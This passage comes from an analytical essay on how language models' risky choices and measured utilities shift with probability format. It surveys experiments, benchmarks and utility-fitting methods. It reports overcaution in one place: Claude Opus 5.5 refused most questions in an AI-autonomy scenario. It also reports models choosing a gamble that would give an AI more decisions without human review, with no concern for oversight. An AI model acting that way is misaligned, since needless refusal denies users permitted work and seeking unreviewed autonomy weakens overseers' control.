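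Older models often worked out the number and then let the story overrule it. Newer ones more often ignored the story. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. (Written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what actually produced a choice, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge.)

Telling a model a gamble's expected value doesn't ensure that it will choose by that value. In an experiment on the size of the stakes, where the prompt stated the expected value, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the gamble at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share given up rose from 10% to 24%.

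The St. Petersburg game is an extreme case. In the usual version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss, so the expected value is infinite. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) had models compute the expected value before naming the most they would pay to play. Of 28 answers, 23 were still finite, and the median was $10 or $20, depending on how much randomness the experimenters allowed in the output.

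So the ability to compute expected value can't be the whole explanation. Newer models seem more likely to act on the result.

### Any settled rule might do

Mikaelson and colleagues found that models' choices could be steady without following expected value. In some scenarios, the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Models avoided the gamble even when it had the higher expected value, and they kept avoiding it when the researchers changed the prompt. In other scenarios, the bad outcome was just a lower quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Choices in these scenarios were equally far from expected value, but they shifted easily when the prompt changed.

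The certainty equivalent shifted much less in three scenarios with a threshold than in three without one. Measured as a share of the distance between the gamble's worst and best outcomes, the shifts were 0.01 to 0.06 with a threshold and 0.15 to 0.24 without. On the 20-Token gamble, that would be 0.2 to 1.2 Tokens against 3.0 to 4.8. Mikaelson and colleagues call the threshold scenarios essentially frozen, which overstates their stability at the upper end of the range.

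They tentatively conclude that a model is steady when the situation lets it commit to one rule, such as "maximize expected value" or "never risk closing the bridge". Without an obvious rule, the model decides afresh each time which consideration matters most, and small changes in the text can change that decision.

This could produce a format effect even if a model reads every number correctly. Suppose the model follows expected value with probability q and otherwise takes the sure amount. When the gamble has the higher expected value, the model gambles with probability q. If one wording gives q = 0.8 and another gives q = 0.4, it goes from usually gambling to usually declining. Its answers to an identical prompt also vary, with variance q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5 and zero when the model always follows the same rule. Models whose answers vary more on a repeated prompt should therefore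 also tend to change their answers more when the prompt is reworded. Claude Opus 5 had the largest spread of the four frontier models on both measures, but four models are too few to establish the link.

Two of Opus 5's published responses look like this kind of wavering. The model plays a pension fund manager choosing between a fund that returns 5% a year and one that returns either 12% or 2%, with equal chances. Both responses calculate that a dollar grows over ten years to $1.63 in the safe fund and to $2.16 on average in the risky one, but one picks the safe fund and the other picks the risky one. Each supports its choice with a standard formula for risk aversion, and neither makes an arithmetic error. Judging by the figures, the response that picks the safe fund applies the formula to wealth after ten years, which makes the risky fund equivalent to a guaranteed return of about 3.7% a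 year. The other applies it to a single year's return, which makes the risky fund equivalent to a guaranteed 5.9%.

The single-rule explanation also accounts for an exception to the trend. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5, but it refused to answer many of the questions. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A recent model that is good at arithmetic can still react strongly to presentation if the presentation affects which rule it applies.

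A threshold rule would make a model steady across probability formats, but not in a useful way, because the model's choices wouldn't depend on the size of the probability. A model that rejects any gamble that might close the bridge would do so whether the chance was 30% or 3%, and however it was written. All the gambles in these scenarios had even odds, so it isn't known whether the rule would hold for a chance of 1 in 1,000.

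### What training for reasoning changes

The GPT generations differ in too many ways to show which part of training matters. Some developers release several versions of a model, which let Ge and colleagues make closer comparisons. Each pair below consists of a conversational version and a version of about the same size trained for mathematics or extended reasoning. The figures are fitted decisiveness, from 0.01 (random choice) to 1,000.

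| Model | Stated chances, gains | Stated chances, losses | Records, gains | Records, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 | 7 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 0.01 | 17 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 1,000 | 668 | 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 121 | 4.80 | 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |

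When the prompt stated the chances, the reasoning version was far more decisive in every pair, and its choices closely matched expected value. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference between the two kinds of model.

The advantage didn't always carry over to another format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was almost perfectly decisive when the chances were stated, but when it was given records of past payoffs, it was nearly as erratic as its conversational counterpart. It may have learned to solve textbook-style problems that supply the probabilities, but not to work out a probability from a list. A model that is highly decisive in both formats isn't necessarily steady across them, because it can firmly follow one ranking when it reads chances and a different one when it reads records.

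The Olmo pair complicates the conclusion about mathematics. Its developers trained both models in stages, beginning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The conversational version started that stage from the reasoning version's fine-tuned checkpoint, so it had already received the early reasoning training, but it was still less decisive. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the later stages, which use preference comparisons and automatically checked answers. They suggest that the two versions diverge mainly during supervised fine-tuning.

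That leaves at least two possibilities. The conversational fine-tuning may have weakened the model's ability to calculate, or the model may still be able to calculate but not do so because it has learned to answer directly. A reasoning model typically works through a problem before replying, even if the prompt asks only for "A" or "B". The models in each pair therefore differ in how much reasoning they do before answering, as well as in training.

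The prompts that asked conversational models to explain their choices don't fully separate the two. Most of these models followed expected value more closely when they had to add one sentence of explanation. A brief mathematical explanation often helped less than the single sentence. Ge and colleagues suggest that without mathematical training, such a request only makes a model wordier. But the prompts asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could answer first and calculate afterwards, too late to affect the choice. Ge and colleagues say they didn't distinguish between the two orders. Mikaelson and colleagues asked for the reasoning before the answer, which brought early models closer to neutral.

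These pairs make it plausible that a model which works through the numbers will be steadier across percentages, decimals and fractions, although none of them compared those formats. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues, however, that a model capable of reasoning need not choose coherently, and finds that models' default attitudes to risk depend on how the options are presented.

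### Do models copy people?

People also respond to format, and language models learn from text that people wrote. A model that treats "20 out of 100" as more alarming than "20%" may have learned this reaction from people. If so, steadier models are those in which something else, such as calculation, overrides the learned reaction.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested how readily models copy people's preferences. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were told about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. One Tenit was worth one Tana, but people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. Because the currencies have equal value, the lottery is always worth 10 of either currency. Half of the runs reversed the currencies' roles.

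The models copied less often when copying lowered the expected value, but they didn't stop. With a sure amount of 10, copying doesn't lower the expected value, and in 37.5% of runs the model took the sure amount if it was in the popular currency but not if it was in the other. With a sure amount of 5, copying halves the expected value, and the figure fell to 17.0%.

In the next experiment, the prompt said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount if the currencies were worth the same, so this choice doesn't show that people like Tenits more. The models still copied people's choices about as strongly as before. In all its written answers, GPT-4o treated the choices as evidence that people preferred the currency.

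In other experiments, both models read descriptions of how people had responded to coin-toss bets. They became more averse to losses after reading that people were, and it made no difference whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583. GPT-4o also weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading a scientific abstract that reported strong loss aversion, compared with 1.04 times after one that reported almost none and 1.09 times with no abstract. The abstract experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, which is close to telling it to copy the abstract.

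The bigger limitation is that the experiments put all of the human behaviour in the prompt. They show that models from 2024 follow descriptions of people's choices, sometimes absurdly, but not that a model's reaction to "3 in 10" comes from human reactions in its training text. Ge and colleagues' data also fit poorly with pure copying, which shouldn't make models more inconsistent than people. The order of the options and the switch between gains and losses affected the conversational models far more than they affected people, and no frontier model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's.

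### Observations that would separate the explanations

The cost of an error won't separate them. Copying shrinks as it becomes more expensive, but so would the effect of careless arithmetic, which is less likely to change the answer when one option is much better. Four other comparisons would be more informative:

- Direction. Copying predicts the human pattern, in which "1 in 250" seems larger than "0.4%". Failed calculations could push choices either way.
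- Difficulty. "17 in 340" and "5 in 100" are both 5%, but the first takes more work. If failed calculation causes format effects, they should grow with the difficulty of the division and disappear when the model has a calculator. If copying causes them, easy fractions should produce them too.
- Unfamiliar formats. An experimenter could invent a unit, say the "dal", and define 100 dals as certainty. People have no known reaction to "30 dals" for a model to copy, whereas a model that calculates should treat it like 30%.
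- Responses with correct arithmetic. Suppose a model writes "0.3 × 20 = 6" in every format and still gambles more often in one of them. Misreading can't be the cause. Copying could be, and so could a change in which rule the model applies.

The last comparison needs only the choices and written reasoning from an experiment like Mikaelson and colleagues' test of five wordings, ideally using chances less familiar than 50%.

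Both explanations may be partly right. A model might calculate when it can and fall back on human habits when the calculation favors neither option. In the currency experiment, GPT-4o copied most when both options had the same expected value. When it judged all six coin-toss bets together instead of one at a time, what it had read about people affected only its judgment of the bet with equal gains and losses.

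### Removing the difference from the text

The main test of a remedy is in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, which introduced FrameBench-HPS, a set of 2,880 prompts built from 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one scenario, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One version of the prompt gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that it won't. The model has to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

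Across seven models, stating the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed the recommendation in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons, or 32.4%. Only 42 of these changes were between "yes" and "no", and the rest were into or out of "uncertain". In 92% of all the changes, the failure wording moved the model toward "no", either from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain".

The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini and between 22% and 33% for the others. GPT-5, at 33%, was no steadier than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, at 29%. This is less surprising if steadiness depends on having a calculation to do. The startup prompt doesn't say how much a positive outcome would pay or a bad one would cost, so the models can't compute an expected value.

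Some of these changes must be sampling noise. To measure it, the researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and put each version to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times. Two answers to the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, and answers to different versions would disagree at the same rate if mentioning failure made no difference. They disagreed 34.3% of the time, so noise explains only a small part of the effect.

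The researchers then tried two remedies on the same scenarios and models. The measure used here pairs the answers to the two versions in order, first with first and second with second, and is 34.2% without a remedy.

| Remedy | Recommendations that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 34.2% |
| Instruction to work out both chances and ignore the phrasing | 22.8% |
| Both chances written out in the prompt | 6.7% |

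The researchers use the term "probability canonicalization" for writing out both chances. It turns the success version and the failure version into the same sentence, which gives a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of none. The two prompts are then identical, so the comparison is between repeated runs of one prompt. The result was therefore almost certain to be close to the noise level, and it was (6.7% against 7.1%). Canonicalization removes the difference between the prompts but doesn't make the model less sensitive to format.

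The instruction is the more revealing test because the two texts still differ and the model has to do the translation itself. It removed about a third of the changes, so the models could partly correct for the phrasing when told how. Choices still changed 22.8% of the time, which is three times the noise level.

For lotteries with exact chances, a program could remove the effect by rewriting "0.30", "3/10" and "3 in 10" as "30%" before the model sees them. This would not work for "likely", a deck with an unexplained draw or a record of past payoffs. Someone also has to pick the standard form. If a model values a lottery at 9 Tokens when the chances are percentages and at 8 when they are fractions, converting everything to either form would make its answers consistent, but that consistency is no reason to prefer one value over the other.

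### Consistent advice can still be bad advice

A model that answered "no" to all 2,880 prompts would get a perfect consistency score. The benchmark can't penalize this because most of its scenarios don't specify what the user wants or how much each outcome matters to them, so there is often no correct recommendation. The researchers treat consistency and correctness as separate properties.

Some sensitivity to phrasing may be reasonable when a model gives advice. A user who mentions only the chance of failure may be worried, or may be looking for permission to say no, and a human adviser would probably notice. Writing out both chances removes that hint along with the bias. Such hints matter less in a lottery experiment, where the experimenter has already specified the prizes and the chances.

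Calculation can also make a model steady for a poor reason. In the autonomy scenario, one option let the AI system make 34 of every 100 decisions without human review. The other gave a 50% chance of 80 and a 50% chance of 10, with the lower number resulting from a safety review prompted by errors. In their published responses, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol both chose the gamble because its average, 45, was higher than 34. They would presumably choose it however the prompt wrote the 50%, but neither response addressed whether more unreviewed decisions were a good thing.

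## What does a format effect do to the utility that is measured?

In an invented example, a researcher sets u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1 and uses the standard gamble to measure a model's utility for $40. When chances are written as percentages, the model is indifferent between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100. When the chance is a fair draw from a deck of 100 cards, the model is indifferent if 60 of the cards are winning cards. The measured u($40) is therefore 0.50 with percentages and 0.60 with the deck.

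Changing the zero or the unit cannot reconcile the two scales. Both assign 0 to $0 and 1 to $100, so the only permissible conversion between them leaves every value unchanged, and the difference between 0.50 and 0.60 remains.

The disagreement also affects choices. The model chooses a 55% chance of $100 over $40, but it takes the $40 when the same chance is described as a deck with 55 winning cards.

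The ten-point gap in the middle of the range can become a threefold difference for a long shot if the researcher fits a curve and uses it for other gambles. With a common choice, the power curve u(x) = (x/100)^r, the percentage answer gives r = 0.76 and the deck answer gives r = 0.56. The certainty equivalent of a 10% chance of $100 is then $4.77 on the first curve and $1.61 on the second.

### Giving each format its own weights

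One way to rescue a single utility is to let the format change the decision weight instead. Write w_percent(0.50) for the weight the model gives to "50%" and w_deck(0.60) for the weight it gives to 60 winning cards in 100. Since u($100) = 1, the two indifferences become

u($40) = w_percent(0.50) and u($40) = w_deck(0.60).

Both hold if w_percent(0.50) = w_deck(0.60). The same idea lies behind matching probabilities for phrases such as "likely".

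This repair keeps a single utility for $40 but no longer determines its value. If the model weights percentages at their stated probability, u($40) is 0.50. If it weights the deck that way instead, u($40) is 0.60. It might also give both chances a weight of 0.40. Then u($40) is 0.40, which is proportional to the money, and all of the model's caution comes from the weights.

The repair, a separate weight function for each format, also fits the answers too easily. Suppose the model gives up a sure $20 for a chance of $100 only when that chance is at least 30% in the percentage format, or at least 35 winning cards in a deck of 100. Setting w_percent(0.30) = w_deck(0.35) fits both answers. As long as larger sure amounts require higher chances in both formats, some pair of weight functions will fit every answer, so testing more sure amounts can't refute the repair.

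A direct comparison can test the repair. The model chooses between a 50% chance of $100 and a draw from a deck of 100 cards, 60 of which win $100. The prizes are identical, so the utility of money doesn't affect the choice. Each option is exactly as good as $40, so the repair predicts indifference. If the model takes the deck nearly every time, the repair fails, because no assignment of one number to each option can rank the deck above the 50% chance while making both equal to $40.

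Taking the deck is the sensible choice because it offers a 60% chance of the same prize instead of 50%. A model that is indifferent between the two options, as transitivity requires, violates dominance, though doubt about whether the draw is fair could excuse this. So a model that has the two original indifferences and believes the draw is fair must violate either transitivity or dominance.

Over 50 repeats, an indifferent model would take the deck between about 18 and 32 times, but so would a model that always picks the first option, if the experimenter alternates the order. It's better to vary the number of winning cards and find where the model switches. The repair predicts a switch at 60 winning cards, while a model that only compares the two chances switches at 50.

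Putting "50%" and "60 cards in 100" side by side may also prompt a conversion that the model doesn't make when it sees only one of them. A second test changes the prize to $200 and compares each format with sure amounts in its own conversation. If w_percent(0.50) equals w_deck(0.60), a 50% chance of $200 and a 60-card chance of $200 must have the same certainty equivalent. A model could pass this test and still take the deck in the direct comparison. Its weights would then depend on what it is comparing, as well as on the format.

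### Formats can agree and still give the wrong utility

Now suppose that the format makes no difference. The model gives the same weight, 0.40, to "50%", "0.50", "5 in 10" and 50 cards in 100, and its utility for money is proportional to the amount. It is then indifferent between $40 and an even chance of $100 in every format. The researcher finds perfect description invariance but calculates u($40) as 0.50 each time, when it is actually 0.40.

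The error can also occur at chances other than 50%. If the weight of a chance p is p^1.32, which gives 0.40 at 50%, then an amount that the researcher assigns a utility of 0.25 has a true utility of 0.16, and one assigned 0.75 has a true utility of 0.68. Every measured utility between the two ends of the scale is too high, and all the formats give the same wrong values.

More gambles of the same sort won't reveal the mistake, because a model with proportional utility and probability weights of p^1.32 makes the same choices between a sure amount and a chance of one prize as a model that has a utility of x^0.76 and uses the stated probabilities as weights. Their choices can differ only when a lottery has two prizes above zero. A lottery that pays $100 or $50 with equal chances is worth $70 to the first model (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50) and about $74 to the second.

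This matters for a result from Tak and colleagues, who estimated both decision weights and the curvature of utility. Their weight function is w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α), their utility is x^ρ, and their lotteries pay one prize or nothing. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, both functions came out close to a straight line. Straight lines are the simplest description of a model that follows expected value, but not the only one. If the prize is G and the sure amount is S, such a model gambles whenever p × G exceeds S, which is equivalent to √p × √G exceeding √S. Its choices therefore fit a square-root utility with square-root weights just as well. In general, certainty equivalents from such lotteries determine the ratio β/ρ but not β and ρ separately.

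Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used lotteries with two non-zero prizes and chances written in percentages. They fitted many families of utility function to the choices of six open models, then tested the fits on choices they had held back. The best family predicted 94% of these correctly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They rightly warn that researchers should check the fit before interpreting the curve. However, their expected utility formula weights each prize by its stated chance, so if a model distorts the chances, the distortion appears as curvature or poor fit. They report that many of the best-fitting curves aren't concave, as if the models liked risk. A model that overweights its chances of winning the larger prize could produce the same result even if its utility for money were concave.

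The same limit applies to *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), in which a language model estimates how much a person values flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms. The paper tests whether the model's answers to several types of question fit a single utility in dollars. If they don't, and the person has such a utility, at least one type of question must misestimate it. But the utility could still be wrong even if all the answers fit it.

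### What an average over formats hides

A researcher who knows about format effects might ask each question in several formats and average the answers. In the $40 example, suppose the model switches sharply, at 50% with percentages and at 60 cards with the deck. These are the shares of trials in which it gambles:

| Chance of $100 | Percentages | Deck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
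| 55% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A curve fitted to the average crosses one half at about 55%, so the researcher reports u($40) = 0.55, which doesn't match the utility in either format. The average also makes the model look indifferent at 55%, although it has firm and opposite preferences in the two formats.

Adding more formats does not make the average settle on a fixed value, because the average depends on which formats are added. Suppose the researcher adds decimals and fractions, and the model treats both like percentages. The model now switches at 50% in three of the four formats, so the average switching point falls to 52.5% and the measured utility falls from 0.55 to 0.525, although the model has not changed. Averaging also hides differences between formats, since a model that gives 0.40 in one format and 0.60 in another has the same average as a model that gives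 0.50 in both.

Averaging over the order of the options is easier to defend than averaging over formats, because a bias towards whichever option comes first then helps both equally. If writing the chances as decks makes gambles less attractive, averaging over formats doesn't cancel the effect, because the sure amount is never made less attractive in the same way.

### Stated chances are supposed to remove belief

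Helzner's July 2026 paper gives the most explicit account of how stated chances help to measure a utility. In his softmax model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their expected utilities multiplied by α, which measures how closely choices track expected utility. Helzner uses the stated chances as the probabilities in this formula, so the model can't explain the same choices by pairing different beliefs with different utilities.

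The $40 example shows how this identifies a utility. Let v be the unknown u($40). Offer the agent $40 against a 50% chance of $100, and then $40 against an 80% chance. The log-odds of gambling are

α × (0.50 − v) and α × (0.80 − v).

Suppose the observed log-odds are 0 and 3. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.30 × α = 3, so α = 10, and then v = 0.50. Helzner proves more generally that choices between stated lotteries determine α and all the utilities, provided there are enough suitably different lotteries and the choices connect them. The 15 lotteries over three outcomes in his simulations meet this condition.

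Decision weights that depend on the format undo this. The equations become

α × (w_f(0.50) − v) and α × (w_f(0.80) − v),

where f is the format. There are now four unknowns and still only two equations. Adding a third chance adds an equation and another unknown weight. Repeating everything with a deck adds two equations and two more weights. The weight has taken the place of the belief that stated chances were meant to remove, and it trades off against utility in the same way. Helzner's proof remains correct, but its premise, that the number in the text is the number in the choice, no longer holds.

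Choices between sure outcomes could in principle supply the missing information. In the softmax model, the log-odds of taking $40 over nothing are α × v. If α is 10, an agent with v = 0.50 takes nothing about 7 times in 1,000, and an agent with v = 0.40 about 18 times. One could therefore measure the utility by counting how often the agent makes this mistake. But this relies heavily on the softmax formula being accurate, and many current models would probably never make the mistake.

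A better option is a procedure that economists call the trade-off method. It keeps the same chance on both sides so that the weight cancels:

1. Offer a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise $20, against a 50% chance of x and otherwise nothing. Find the x that makes the model indifferent, and call it x₁.
2. Replace the $100 with x₁, repeat the question, and call the new answer x₂.
3. If w is the weight on the larger prize and 1 − w the weight on the smaller one, both answers imply a utility step of (1 − w)/w × (u($20) − u($0)). The step from $100 to x₁ is therefore equal in utility to the step from x₁ to x₂, whatever w is.

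A model with proportional utility and a weight of 0.50 answers $120 and then $140. With a weight of 0.40, it answers $130 and then $160. The answers differ, but the steps are equal in dollars in both cases, which correctly shows that the utility is proportional. Running the method once with percentages and once with a deck would show whether the format changes the weights or the utility. The method assumes that the weight stays the same when the prizes change, and an error in x₁ carries over into x₂.

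### Why the added lotteries helped so little

In a simulation of 100 randomly drawn agents, replacing half of the 50 choices without stated chances with 25 choices between stated lotteries narrowed Helzner's utility estimates by under 1%, even with literal weights. The typical error of the estimates didn't detectably change. Doubling the choices without stated chances from 25 to 50, however, cut the error in α by 27%.

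The likely reason is that the simulated agents choose very erratically. Half of them have an α below 1, and even an agent with α = 1 chooses $0 over a sure $100 in 27% of trials. For choices between $40 and a lottery that is about equally good, the standard error of v after n choices is roughly 2/(α√n). With α = 1 and 25 choices, the standard error is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choices provide almost no evidence about the utility.

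The standard error is much smaller for a more decisive agent. It falls to 0.06 for a model that takes $100 over nothing 999 times in 1,000, which has an α of about 7. It would fall to 0.02 at an α of about 20, the typical value Helzner started from when he studied real models choosing among insurance claims. The figure of under 1% applies to noisy agents and to lotteries that Helzner did not design to be informative, so it shouldn't be carried over to current models. He names a better set of lotteries as future work. His application to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't show whether the figure holds for them, because it uses the version of his statistical model without stated lotteries.

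For a decisive model, the format is a larger concern than sampling error. At α = 20, 25 well-placed choices in each format would easily separate 0.50 from 0.60, since the standard error of the difference is under 0.03. But if the researcher uses only one format, thousands more choices would only give a more precise estimate of the number that format produces.

### The lottery test in *Utility Engineering*

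The best-known evidence that language models have utilities comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each model about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and the model had to answer "A" or "B".

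They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If two means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome Φ(1) = 84% of the time. The fit chooses the means and variances that best reproduce all the observed shares.

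In the lottery test, Mazeika and colleagues estimate the utility U(L) of a lottery from the model's choices, as if the lottery were one more outcome. They also calculate its expected utility from the fitted utilities of the prizes. If the model follows expected utility, the two should match. The average gap between them was smaller in more capable models. In the later version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference, the correlation between this gap and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was −87.4%.

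They found a weaker trend, with a correlation of −67.6%, for what they call implicit lotteries, where the model has to judge the chances itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be an average over the possible candidates. This isn't a comparison of formats, because the outcomes also differ, and the result depends on the model's beliefs about the election.

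One strength of the lottery test is that the probability format can't affect the prizes' utilities, because they come from choices that involve no chances. But the test depends on the distances between those utilities as well as their order. Suppose $0, $40 and $100 have utilities of 0, 0.50 and 1. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then exactly as good as $40. If $40 had a utility of 0.25 instead, the order would be the same but the gamble would be better than $40. Mazeika and colleagues describe a utility based on pairwise preferences as unique only up to changes that preserve the order. The distances come from the Thurstonian fit, which infers them from how consistently the model chooses. A small gap in the lottery test therefore supports two assumptions together, that the fit has the distances right and that the model averages utilities weighted by the stated chances.

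Noise may also explain part of the trend. If a model answers almost at random, the utilities fitted to its answers mean little, for prizes and lotteries alike, and this alone will make the gap large. As models become more consistent, the gap should shrink somewhat, even if their probability weights stay distorted.

### Did the test vary the format?

The paper does not seem to test different ways of writing the same chances. The only standard lottery it quotes is "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". The appendices print examples of sure outcomes and the general form of the question, but no lottery prompts. They also include robustness checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, none of which changes how a chance is written. These checks cover seven languages, changes in punctuation and spelling, rewordings of the question, different labels for the options, and long software logs placed before the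 question.

The utilities barely changed in those checks, but the checks measured change by the correlation between two lists of utilities, which would be a poor way to detect a format effect. For example, a format might lead the model to give each chance p a weight of p², so that a 50% chance counts as 25%. For lotteries with chances of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, the correlation between the original and distorted chances would still be 0.98.

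Mazeika and colleagues have evidence to support averaging over the order of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever was listed first. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. They conclude that "always A" is how the model expresses indifference, and they show that averaging over orders improves predictions of other choices. A similar argument about format would be wrong. The model in the $40 example also changes its choice only when the options are close, between 50% and 60%, but it isn't indifferent there, because with percentages it would take the 55% chance every time.

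If the model in the example has a fitted utility of 0.50 for $40, its utility for a 50% chance of $100 is also 0.50. This equals the lottery's expected utility, so the model passes the lottery test perfectly with percentages. A deck with 60 winning cards also has a utility of 0.50, but its expected utility is 0.60, so the model fails the test by 0.10 with the deck. A trend measured with percentages could therefore be real and still not hold for decks.

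The same design could measure the weights directly. For a lottery with chance p of $100 and otherwise nothing, written in format f, the weight is

w_f(p) = (U(L) − U($0)) / (U($100) − U($0)).

Since the three utilities come from the same fit, this would show whether the model takes percentages, decks or neither at face value, which the two indifferences in the example can't show. The answer would be only as accurate as the Thurstonian distances. The prizes would also need to be far enough apart in utility, because the weight is hard to estimate from the choices if $100 and $0 are close together on a scale that also includes an asteroid impact.

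### Later replications

The part of the experiment without lotteries has replicated on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the pairwise choices with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. This is good evidence of a stable ranking of sure outcomes, but it doesn't test how models weigh chances, because none of the choices involved any.

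Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the utilities predicted anything other than answers to "A or B". They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. A plain request for more effort raised the equivalent figure to 76.8%. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) likewise classes the choices in *Utility Engineering* as stated preferences, and reports that Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

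No one seems to have published a replication of the lottery test that varies the probability format. A few dozen sure amounts of money, rather than all 500 outcomes, would be enough to set the utility scale. Researchers could then give the model the same lotteries with the chances written as percentages, fractions and fair draws from a deck, and measure the gap between U(L) and expected utility separately for each format.

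## Do format effects show that there is no utility to measure?

The model in the $40 example has a measured utility of 0.50 with percentages and 0.60 with a deck of cards. This difference could mean that the model has no utility for $40 at all, so neither number measures a real utility. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over whether the same conclusion follows for people, and they have proposed several other interpretations of sensitivity to wording.

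### Do choosers make up their preferences on the spot?

Slovic argues that people construct the value of a gamble when they are asked for it, using whatever the question makes prominent. A different question produces a different value, and neither existed beforehand. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires, siding with the one who says pitches are nothing until he calls them over the two who say they call pitches as they see them or as they are.

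The gaps between answers can be so large that they are hard to explain as noise in measuring a single preference. In one experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other respondents saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make them equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives.

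Preference reversals between choosing and pricing have also persisted in experiments meant to eliminate them. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with an experiment designed to address thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work, but they still found reversals.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is a summary of choices, so it requires only that the answers agree, not that a value is stored before the question. Language models compute each answer afresh from the text in front of them, but those answers can still agree, just as a pocket calculator works out 7 × 8 afresh each time and always gets 56. In the $40 example, the choices conflict only for chances between 50% and 60%, so most of the model's ranking still holds.

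Tversky and Kahneman draw a different conclusion from people's failures of invariance: no theory can describe both how people choose and how they ought to. In their theory, a person first forms a picture of the problem, which depends on the wording, and then evaluates that picture using a value function and decision weights, which stay the same across wordings. If models work in a similar way, a format could change the picture without changing the values.

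### Could the wording carry information?

Sher and McKenzie (2006) point out that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers don't pick their words at random. They call descriptions "information equivalent" only if the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. They argue that a framing effect is irrational only when the descriptions are equivalent in this stricter sense.

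*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that a speaker's choice of wording conveys information. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full. In another experiment, participants read about either a very impressive or a very unimpressive research team, then described its record to a manager. Those who had read about the impressive team were more likely to report its successes than its failures. A manager who gives more money to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" may therefore be responding sensibly to information in the wording. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) discuss the same explanation for "90% chance of winning" and "10% chance of losing".

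A reader might infer from "3 in 10" that someone counted ten cases, so the figure is rough, and from "30%" that someone calculated it. How the figure was produced could matter in a medical forecast, but it shouldn't matter in an objective lottery, where a program draws the outcome with exactly the stated chance.

McKenzie and colleagues also require this defence to show that the circumstances that lead speakers to use a wording justify the listener's reaction to it. They know of no such demonstration for the classic choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. Both options in those problems come in the same wording, so it isn't clear why a hint would favour one of them. Probability formats avoid that difficulty, since only the gamble contains a chance. The defence would still need evidence that people write "3 in 10" and "30%" in different circumstances, and that those circumstances make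 a gamble better or worse.

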